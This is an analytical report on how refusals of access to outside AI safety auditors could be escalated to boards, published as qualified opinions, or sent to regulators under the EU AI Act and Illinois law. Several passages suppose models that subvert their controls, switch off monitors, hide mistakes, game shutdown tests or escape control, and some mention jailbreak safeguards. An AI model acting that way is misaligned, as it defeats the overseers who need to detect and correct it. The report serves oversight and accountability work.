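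The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed. He said that many other times it had asked for more information before a final review, which had also held up a release. Kolter said there had been no pushback. His testimony suggests that the committee can obtain records when it asks for them. It could presumably do the same after an auditor's complaint, although Kolter was describing requests that began with the committee.

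Its independence and resources are less impressive. In late 2025 it had four members, including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. All its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the corporation. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to designate another. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

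The coalition has an interest in presenting this arrangement as weak, and some of its criticism is based on a lack of public information. OpenAI may have given the committee help it hasn't announced. But if the committee has no staff, its members have to read an auditor's complaint, question the executives and judge the technical reasons for the refusal themselves, in whatever time their other jobs leave them.

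It is also unclear what the committee's governing documents require after a refusal. OpenAI hasn't published the resolution that defines the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. An executive could therefore argue that an auditor's access is a contract or confidentiality issue that the committee has no say in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. Material changes to the framework go to the committee, but the framework has no provision for telling anyone that OpenAI has refused an evaluator's request. Transluce's right to approach the committee comes from its own agreement.

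"The board" can also mean any of three groups at OpenAI. The nonprofit and the corporation each have a board, and for the purposes of European Union rules, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk under the framework. A complaint about a model sold in Europe might reasonably go to all three. Unless an agreement names the recipient, each group could assume that another was handling the complaint.

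Anthropic divides authority differently. Its board oversees the company, but the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

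An evaluator whom Anthropic refused access would need the board more than the Trust, because the directors can instruct the chief executive to provide a record. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, which could change how the company treats auditors over several years but wouldn't produce a set of transcripts this month. The trustees could still ask questions, and the directors they chose would have reason to answer. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust includes no procedure for auditors whom the company has refused. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director, so an auditor complaining about his decision would want the other directors to discuss it without him.

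### Whether directors can handle the complaints

Critics of taking refusals to the board can point out that directors have little time, may not understand the technical dispute, and often owe their positions to the people they supervise.

The demand on the committee's time is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Suppose four assessors make 40 requests each and the company refuses or narrows a quarter of them. The committee would receive 40 notices in a few months and would probably stop reading them carefully. Financial auditors avoid this by reporting only "significant" difficulties. AI auditors might reasonably report only refusals that prevent them from answering a question they had agreed on with the company, which could reduce the 40 notices to three or four.

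The auditor would have to decide which refusals met the threshold, as a financial auditor does, because a manager could classify every refusal as minor. A dozen small refusals may together hide something important even if the auditor thinks none is worth reporting alone. A short list of them would let directors notice the pattern.

Expertise is harder to supply, but it seems to affect whose side directors take. In *The Effects of Corporate Governance Experience and Financial-Reporting and Audit Knowledge*, Todd DeZoort and Steven Salterio (2001) gave 68 audit committee members a case in which an auditor and management disagreed about an accounting policy. Members with more experience as independent directors, and those who knew more about auditing, supported the auditor more. Members who were both directors and senior managers tended to support management more. Vélez and Vince, who run their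 own companies, have a similar combination of roles.

This was a hypothetical dispute over accounting, and the members had no real company to protect. The study shows which directors expressed more support for an auditor, but not whether an auditor obtained a withheld record. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals* (Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal, 2003) covers real companies whose auditors had issued new warnings that the company might not survive. Auditors were less likely to lose the client when the audit committee was more independent, had more governance experience and owned less of the company's stock. Companies with such committees may differ in other ways, so the committees may not have caused the whole difference. Still, both studies suggest that sending complaints to a committee helps an auditor more if the committee's members are independent and understand the work.

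An AI company could also give its directors expert help. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies set up internal audit departments that report directly to the board. The proposal builds on an earlier argument by Jonas Schuett and on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must assign responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But a company could comply by reporting the results of the checks it allowed, without mentioning the ones it refused.

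Gomez and colleagues propose that such a department examine three levels: the models, the technical systems around them, and the company's decision-making. They prefer a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive works inside the company and brings in outside specialists as needed. The most sensitive records could stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone, while the specialists work from answers that someone inside the company has validated. If the company withholds technical information altogether, they want the internal auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

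This arrangement could help a board deal with an outside auditor's complaint. A chief audit executive could read the disputed record, tell the directors whether the security reason for the refusal was genuine, and suggest a safer way for the auditor to check the claim. The directors wouldn't have to study training logs themselves or rely on the executive who refused access.

However, Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see an internal department as the company "marking one's own homework". They also cite Schuett's concern that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The board has to protect the chief audit executive from the chief executive, which again raises the problem of the board's own independence. Internal audit can also be too slow. The unscheduled review that Gomez and colleagues suggest for unexpected problems can take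 six to eight weeks, while Transluce's entire first assessment lasts six. Unless the chief audit executive can check a single disputed record without opening a full review, the answer will come after the outside auditor has left.

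## The view that refusals should be published and should limit the auditor's conclusion

People who favor publishing refusals want the auditor to report what the company withheld and to conclude no more than the remaining evidence supports. They rely on the auditor's power to refuse to vouch for claims it hasn't checked. The auditor keeps that power even if the company withholds records and its directors decline to step in.

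Suppose an auditor writes that it found no sign of a model hiding its mistakes. That is reassuring if the auditor searched every transcript from training. If the company handed over a tenth of the transcripts and chose which tenth, the sentence is still true but means very little. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless the auditor describes which transcripts it saw and who chose them.

A published refusal, like a notice to the board, needn't contain any trade secrets. But it makes the company decide whether withholding the record from the auditor is worth the embarrassment.

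### How financial auditors respond to a restriction

Financial auditors have a settled procedure for this. Their international standard on the subject is ISA 705 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. An auditor who meets a serious scope limitation imposed by management goes through four steps:

1. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the directors, unless the directors are all managers themselves.
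3. The auditor looks for other evidence. If it finds enough, the restriction no longer affects the opinion.
4. If it doesn't, the auditor judges how badly the gap could mislead readers, and then qualifies the opinion, disclaims it or withdraws.

The last step depends on whether the possible error is "material" and whether it is "pervasive". An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence people who make decisions based on the accounts. It is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items in the accounts, or if it is confined to items that could make up a substantial part of the accounts. An error in the notes can also be pervasive if the missing information is fundamental to understanding the accounts.

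Suppose a furniture company reports a yearly profit of $10 million. Its auditor decides that errors above $500,000 would matter to lenders and shareholders. The managers won't let her count the stock in one warehouse, which they value at $2 million. If the warehouse is empty, profit falls by a fifth, so the possible error is material. But it affects only a few lines of the accounts, and she has checked the rest. She gives a qualified opinion, saying that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the stock she couldn't count.

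She might not need to. If the managers let her in two months later, she could count the stock then and work backward through deliveries and sales to the end of the year. If the warehouse held only $100,000 of stock, the refusal probably wouldn't change her opinion at all.

Suppose the managers withhold the year's sales records. The auditor can't check the revenue, the money customers owe, the tax bill or the profit. The possible error is pervasive, and an opinion that excluded all of this would cover almost nothing. Under ISA 705, she should withdraw if that is legal and practicable. Otherwise she issues a disclaimer, a formal statement that she can't reach a conclusion because evidence was missing. She can't add a clean opinion on, say, the company's cash, because readers might take comfort from the one part that passed.

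A related standard, ISA 210, covers restrictions that management proposes before the work begins. If the auditor expects the restrictions to make her disclaim an opinion, she generally shouldn't take the job unless the law requires the audit. A company therefore can't easily advertise that it has an auditor while denying her the evidence she needs.

### The same steps with one training run missing

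Suppose an AI company trains a model in six reinforcement learning runs and claims that none of them rewarded the model for subverting its controls. The company gives the auditor the records of five runs but refuses to share those of the sixth, saying they would expose trade secrets.

The auditor first asks again, perhaps offering to read the records on a company laptop while an employee watches. This can work. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them. Reuters reported that they received more complete transcripts after pointing this out, but only on the last of their three visits.

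If the executives refuse again, the auditor tells the board committee and looks for other evidence. It could test versions of the model saved before and after the sixth run to see whether the model became more willing to switch off a monitor. It could read the code that assigned the rewards. It could also ask a company engineer to search the records for certain phrases and report only the number of matches. But the model might behave well because it recognizes the test, or because the developer trained it to pass, as John Steidley warned about shutdown tests. The auditor would also have to trust the count from an engineer who works for the company.

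If these substitutes aren't good enough, the auditor's conclusion depends on the run it couldn't examine. If that run was short and taught the model to fill in spreadsheets, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, saying that it found no reward for subversion in five runs and couldn't assess the sixth. If the sixth run was the largest and came last, it could have changed much of what the earlier runs taught, so the auditor should disclaim any opinion on the company's claim.

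Accounting is an imperfect guide here, because the furniture company's auditor can calculate the largest possible error. If an uncounted warehouse has $2 million of stock on the books, it can't inflate the assets by more than $2 million. The possible error from missing training records has no such limit, since a habit that a model learns in one run can persist through later ones. The AI company has also claimed that subversion was *never* rewarded, which one bad transcript could disprove. The effects of missing training records will therefore probably be pervasive more often than those of missing stock.

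The auditor could avoid a disclaimer by giving an opinion on a smaller claim, namely that five named runs didn't reward subversion. This is honest as long as the company doesn't present it as a finding about the whole model.

AI auditors also have no equivalent of the $500,000 threshold. They haven't agreed how much rewarded subversion would matter, or how large a share of the records an auditor must see. Two competent auditors could respond differently to the same gap, one qualifying its opinion and the other disclaiming. They would need to explain their reasoning in the report, because readers can't look it up in a standard.

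Withdrawal is also less useful in AI safety auditing than in financial auditing. When an auditor resigns from a company listed in the United States, the company must announce the resignation within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, including any over the scope of the audit. This warns investors, whereas an AI safety auditor can quietly end a private contract without anyone else being warned. Unless the contract lets the auditor announce why it left, it would do better to stay and publish a disclaimer.

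### What European platform auditors must explain

European law applies part of this approach to technology companies. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union and the European Commission has designated them. The auditors check whether each company has met its obligations under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

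If the auditors couldn't audit a particular element, or couldn't reach an opinion, they must explain the circumstances and the reasons in their report. For example, if a video platform had deleted the logs that would show how it recommended posts to teenagers, the auditors would have to identify the part they couldn't test and report that the logs were gone. Other reasons may be innocent, such as a feature launched too late in the year to test. Because the auditors have to give reasons, readers can tell innocent gaps from ones like the deleted logs.

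The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, along with its reasons for the removals.

An AI company could copy these reporting rules fairly easily, but the duty that supports them would be harder to copy. Under Article 37, platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. An auditor's report that a platform withheld data may therefore describe a breach of the law, while AI companies are usually free to withhold data from their auditors.

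### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The last of these is the most useful because a list of 12 declined requests might look alarming even if Transluce answered every question it set out to answer, while a single declined request could make the whole assessment inconclusive.

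Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affect Transluce's conclusions, Transluce can tell the public, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings.

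Because the public report can cover only released models, it could omit an important finding even if OpenAI never refused Transluce anything. Suppose Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests fail to detect deception in an internal model. The committee would read about it, but the public report couldn't include it. Readers wouldn't learn of the problem from a list of declined requests either, because OpenAI had granted the request.

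Apollo Research negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It describes OpenAI's agreement to these rights as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable. According to terms quoted by thezvi, each report will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

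OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Readers learn less from this explanation than they would from the evidence, but it should stop OpenAI from using redactions to make a well-supported finding look like an unsupported opinion.

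The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August, OpenAI won't attest to it, and Apollo can't find a log that proves it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation relevant to its monitoring, but probably not that the monitor was off. Readers wouldn't be able to tell whether the missing information was serious.

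A company might also try to redact the description of a refusal. For example, if Transluce asked for transcripts from an unannounced model, the model's existence would be non-public information. Transluce could probably avoid a redaction by writing "an internal model", but readers would then find it harder to judge how much the refusal mattered.

### AEF-1 and the limits of a checklist

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. If several auditors describe their conditions in the same way, readers can compare them and spot rushed assessments, such as SecureBio's, which had only four days with Astra.

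Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes how the AEF-1 standard handles conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. For a recent assessment of Anthropic, the recorded answer was "No", even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. That answer was correct, because the question doesn't cover job talks. Bak-Coleman also found that the AEF-1 checklist in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, didn't show that one of the contributors had recently left OpenAI.

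Questions about access could have a similar weakness. An auditor that proposed to study ten training runs, settled for one and saw all of it could truthfully report that it had received the agreed access. METR had published its proposal, so readers can tell that it settled for less than it wanted. Transluce's promise covers requests it makes during the pilot, but it has not promised to publish what it asked for while negotiating the agreement. A record of access would be more informative if it started with the auditor's original proposal.

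### The negotiations over editorial control

These publication rights followed a private dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and had still wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

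The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might carry proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said this concern leads to arguments over redactions because the information a company considers most valuable can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

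Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

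Anthropic's right of approval is much stronger than OpenAI's right to redact. If OpenAI redacted the evidence for a disclaimer, readers would still see the disclaimer and know that something was missing. Anthropic could hold back the whole report until the auditor removed the disclaimer. It may never do this, and it presents the arrangement as a way to build a working relationship. But an evaluator who needs Anthropic's approval to publish can't promise to tell readers about a refusal.

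Reuters saw a contract that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company treats its refusals as confidential, the evaluator would need permission to disclose them.

OpenAI was less restrictive in the Hugging Face investigation. It redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood, and the two nonprofits edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. But they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings.

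### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Apollo was the first of the four assessors to complain publicly about its access. On December 4, TechCrunch reported Alex Meinke's complaint that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the "full scope" of the assessment. Other outlets repeated TechCrunch's account. Infobae identified that part as a reinforcement learning run and reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had confirmed that OpenAI used more computing power on it than on any other. METR is also studying what OpenAI calls its largest reinforcement learning run, so Apollo and METR may be looking at the same one.

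Chen called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal. He accused Meinke of trying to sway OpenAI's decisions while the two sides were still talking, and said the company was disappointed. In Infobae's account, Chen said that evaluators had access to the run, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* attributes that last point to Meinke.

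Meinke and Chen may be describing the same access. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI expects more to follow this run, but Meinke's "full scope" suggests that Apollo has no commitment to anything more. OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate.

Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had promised in November. The announcement partly supports this. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, records of interventions and flagged behaviors. Access to a single run could include many checkpoints, but it is hard to reconcile with the plural "models". However, OpenAI had kept the right to select which models and checkpoints to share.

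The memo also described the access as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, which financial auditors call a disclaimer. If Meinke is right about the scope, the four claims would have different outcomes.

| Claim Apollo is assessing | What the records of one run could show | Likely conclusion |
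|---|---|---|
| Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their controls | Whether that run rewarded subversion | An opinion on that run only |
| Strong tests don't provoke subversion | How versions of the model saved during the run respond to Apollo's tests | An opinion on that model only |
| Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use | Almost nothing, because the evidence is in records of internal use | A disclaimer |
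| The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable | Whether monitors catch suspicious reasoning during training | A qualified opinion, because reasoning may differ in use |

Apollo Research had explained before the pilot why records like these wouldn't be enough. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model. An auditor can't learn much about internal use or about those controls and procedures from a single training run. EconoTimes reported that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

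A financial auditor who expected to disclaim an opinion would usually decline the job. Apollo had better reasons to accept, since the announced terms seemed to give it enough material for at least a partial answer, and a poor first assessment might lead to a better second one. But by accepting, it let OpenAI announce an independent assessment before anyone knew whether Apollo could complete it.

Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's account of TechCrunch's reporting. This is the main weakness of Apollo's complaint as a public warning. If Apollo had published, for example, that it asked for three months of internal-use logs on December 1 and that OpenAI declined two days later because they were out of scope, readers could have judged the refusal for themselves. Instead, they have to choose between two descriptions of an agreement they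 haven't read. Confidentiality may have prevented Apollo from giving details, or Apollo may have been objecting to OpenAI's reading of the scope before making any particular request.

Chen's objection about timing has some merit. Financial auditors raise a restriction with management and the directors first, and the public normally learns of it when the auditors publish their opinion. A company negotiating in good faith might reasonably resent reading about the talks on social media. But Apollo has only four months. If it waits until its final report to disclose the refusal, OpenAI may already have released the model, and the records could no longer affect the release decision.

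### Who would act on a disclaimer

A disclaimer is powerful in finance because regulators, exchanges and lenders have committed in advance to act on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of a scope limitation. Hong Kong's stock exchange normally suspends trading in a company's shares if its auditor disclaims an opinion. Many loan agreements require accounts with a clean opinion, so a lender may be able to demand repayment if the auditor doesn't give one. The furniture company's managers therefore have good reason to let the auditor into the warehouse.

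Nobody has made comparable commitments about AI models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes what can happen without them. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own external testing had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to help with hacking despite its safeguards). The UK AI Security Institute, a trusted government evaluator, couldn't run proper tests to verify the final version, and it said plainly what it couldn't verify. But no rule made the launch depend on the institute's verification, so the public had only OpenAI's word, as Transformer complained.

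OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could act on a disclaimer, because it can halt a release. It hasn't publicly committed to halting one whenever an assessor can't reach a conclusion, and it might reasonably refuse to, because such a rule would let an assessor delay a product by asking for more evidence than it needed. The committee could still require executives to explain in writing why they want to proceed without the missing evidence.

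Investors may care more about a disclaimer as the companies approach the stock market. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible public offerings. A disclaimer about a company's most important product might interest people deciding whether to buy its shares. But investors mainly care about risks to their money, so a danger that falls mostly on outsiders might not affect the share price much, particularly if the company is growing quickly.

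Lawmakers are another audience for published refusals. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight partly by saying that outside assessors can keep the industry safe. That argument becomes harder to make if those assessors keep reporting that they couldn't reach a conclusion. This may be one reason OpenAI answered Meinke so quickly. But political embarrassment is an unreliable substitute for suspending a share listing, because it depends on whether anyone is paying attention at the time.

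Large customers could create a more predictable consequence through their contracts. A hospital group or a bank might refuse to deploy a model unless an outside auditor had reached a conclusion on certain safety claims. But a competitor might have no auditor, and therefore no disclaimer. Customers who left a company that had published a disclaimer for one that had never let an auditor in would punish the more open company. To avoid this, they would have to treat a missing audit as at least as bad as a disclaimer and ask every supplier the same questions.

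## The view that refusals must reach a regulator

People who want refusals to reach a regulator argue that, outside the company, only a public body with the power to compel access can overturn a refusal. They argue this because a customer who cancels a contract over a disclaimer punishes the company but doesn't get the auditor the missing record.

A company whose training logs show that a model learned to switch off its monitors might accept a week of bad headlines to keep the logs private. It would be more reluctant to risk a fine based on its worldwide revenue or an order to take the model off the market. A regulator is also supposed to act for people who have no contract with the company or shares in it, but who might bear much of the harm if the model escaped its controls.

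To respond to a refusal, a regulator must know about it and have the power to act. A law may contain any of three relevant provisions without the others. A duty to cooperate requires the company to answer the auditor's requests. A notification duty requires someone to report a refusal. A compulsory power lets the regulator demand the material from the company, whether or not an auditor has asked for it.

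### How company law uses each device

Section 499 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 gives a financial auditor "a right of access at all times to the company's books, accounts and vouchers". The auditor can also require directors and employees to provide information and explanations. Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a misleading answer on a material point can go to prison for up to two years. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, punishable by a fine, unless answering wasn't reasonably practicable.

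If the furniture company from the earlier example were British, managers who withheld the year's sales records would therefore be breaking the law as well as risking a disclaimer. The auditor still couldn't seize the records, and her right to them would have force only if a prosecutor were willing to bring a case, or managers believed that one might.

The same Act requires an auditor who stops working for a listed company to write a statement of the reasons, and a copy goes to the authority that regulates auditors. This duty to notify the regulator arises when the auditor leaves. An auditor who is refused information but stays must say in the audit report that the information was missing, so the regulator may learn of the refusal only at the same time as everyone else.

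American law has a faster notification duty in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It works in steps:

1. An auditor who comes across a possible illegal act at a listed company works out whether one probably occurred, then tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows.
2. If the act is material, senior management hasn't dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to change its opinion or resign as a result, the auditor reports to the full board.
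3. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

The company gets a chance to report itself, but it can't stop the report by doing nothing. However, section 10A applies only when the auditor suspects something illegal. A manager can refuse to show the auditor a contract without triggering any of these steps, unless the auditor suspects that the refusal is hiding a crime. Lawmakers would need to change this trigger if they copied section 10A into AI law. An AI company usually breaks no law by refusing a voluntary auditor, so the original wording would miss nearly all the disputes described so far.

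The SEC can also issue its own subpoenas for documents and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce them. It doesn't have to wait for an auditor to complain, but without a complaint it may not know which documents to ask for.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest compulsory power over AI models. Its AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act.

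Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The provider "shall supply the information requested". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so if the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

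The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of what "access" means. The Commission's decision to require access must specify the technical means and the time limit. It can cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the system's state while it is running, which the Commission may also modify. It can also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, two months after the Commission gave itself the power to demand it. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which should prevent it from offering only a chat window when evaluators need access to the model's internals.

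Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request for information, or sends an incomplete or misleading answer can face a fine. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

In the earlier example, a company withheld the records of its sixth training run. The Commission could request the transcripts under Article 91 if it needed them to judge whether the company had assessed its model's risks properly. If the company sent a two-page summary instead, the Commission could treat the answer as incomplete and begin the process of fining it. It could also test the model under Article 92. In an urgent case, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent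 infringement and a risk of serious damage.

### What a refused auditor can do with these powers

Articles 91 and 92 give access to the Commission and the experts it appoints, but not to an auditor working under a private contract. Even if Apollo complained and the Commission obtained every transcript Apollo had wanted, Apollo's report could still contain the same gap. The public might not find out what the transcripts showed either, because the Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential.

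None of the three articles obliges a company or an auditor to report a refusal. An auditor would have to volunteer the information, and the Commission hasn't built a channel for this purpose. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the three it opened in August:

- A general complaints tool, which excludes complaints about the obligations of general-purpose model providers.
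- A channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.
- An anonymous tool for whistleblowers who are professionally connected to a provider, including contractors.

The whistleblower tool seems to fit best, since an auditor under contract is arguably a contractor, but it was designed for individuals with inside knowledge, and an organization like Apollo would usually want to complain under its own name. The auditor could also write to the AI Office, if its contract allowed that. Or it could try to persuade the scientific panel to submit a substantiated request that the Commission seek information from a provider. The Commission doesn't have to act on such a request.

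Articles 91 and 92 also don't mention questioning employees, a gap that matters because Apollo can speak only with people OpenAI picks. The AI Office has wider powers over some finished AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. When it investigates these systems, it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Investigating a chatbot might therefore let the Office interview staff it couldn't interview when investigating the underlying model.

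An auditor's own claim to access rests mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. What is appropriate may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or a more innovative process, and the code doesn't explain what these mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

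- For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators could question the model and receive minimal information.
- For a significant jump in capability, they would get limited access to its internals and substantial information.
- For a step change, or when a release depends on the result, they would get full access to its internals and comprehensive information.

If the AI Office adopted something like this, an auditor could say which level a company had failed to meet. Without such a standard, a company that offers a chat window and one that offers the model's internals can both call their access appropriate. Article 101 doesn't list a breach of the code as a separate ground for a fine, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

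It is unclear whether every large developer must use outside evaluators. NPR described their use as a recommendation under the Act. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it an obligation for very capable models. The Commission connects it to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce those risks. But Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company can comply without signing the code, so it might argue that it had assessed its risks well enough without outsiders. Virkkunen's reading matters because the Commission decides on fines, but the EU's Court of Justice can cancel them.

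### What American states require

Illinois took a different approach in 2026 when it enacted SB 315, which gives auditors a legal claim to access and sends their findings to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the Act.

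McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, notes that the auditor must have access to "reasonably necessary" material. The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. The access requirement is a duty to cooperate, much like the one in the Companies Act, but the word "reasonably" weakens it. A developer could argue that the auditor didn't need the transcripts from an unreleased model to check compliance.

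The Illinois law also comes close to requiring developers to notify regulators of refusals. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain each deviation, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Refusing to give the auditor necessary material would presumably count as a deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

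This is much slower than section 10A. If a developer refused a request in February and the auditor finished its report in September, officials might not hear about the refusal until October. The report also goes through the company, which has an interest in how much of it is redacted. A company that never received a report would have nothing to send, although it would have to explain why it had missed its annual audit.

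Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer with revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. A refusal could still be expensive if it led to repeated violations or bad publicity, but the fine alone wouldn't deter a large company with something to hide. The audits don't begin until January 1, 2028, so none of OpenAI's current assessors can use this law.

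California and New York require no independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Refusing a request for transcripts would not normally count as such an incident, so developers would not normally have to report it. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company could bind itself by promising evaluators access in that framework, but OpenAI's framework makes no such promise.

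| Law | Who can demand access | Whether anyone must report a refused auditor, and to whom | Maximum penalty for refusing | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | The Commission and its appointed experts | No specific duty, but the Commission can ask companies about it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing the Commission | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
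| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, who should get "appropriate" access from companies that sign | None reported | No separate fine | Commission enforcement of the related legal duties began August 2, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The independent auditor, for "reasonably necessary" material | Indirectly, through the audit report, to the emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million for a first violation | Audits begin January 1, 2028 |
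| California SB 53 | No outside auditor | No specific duty | None specific to auditors | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor | No specific duty | None specific to auditors | January 1, 2027 |

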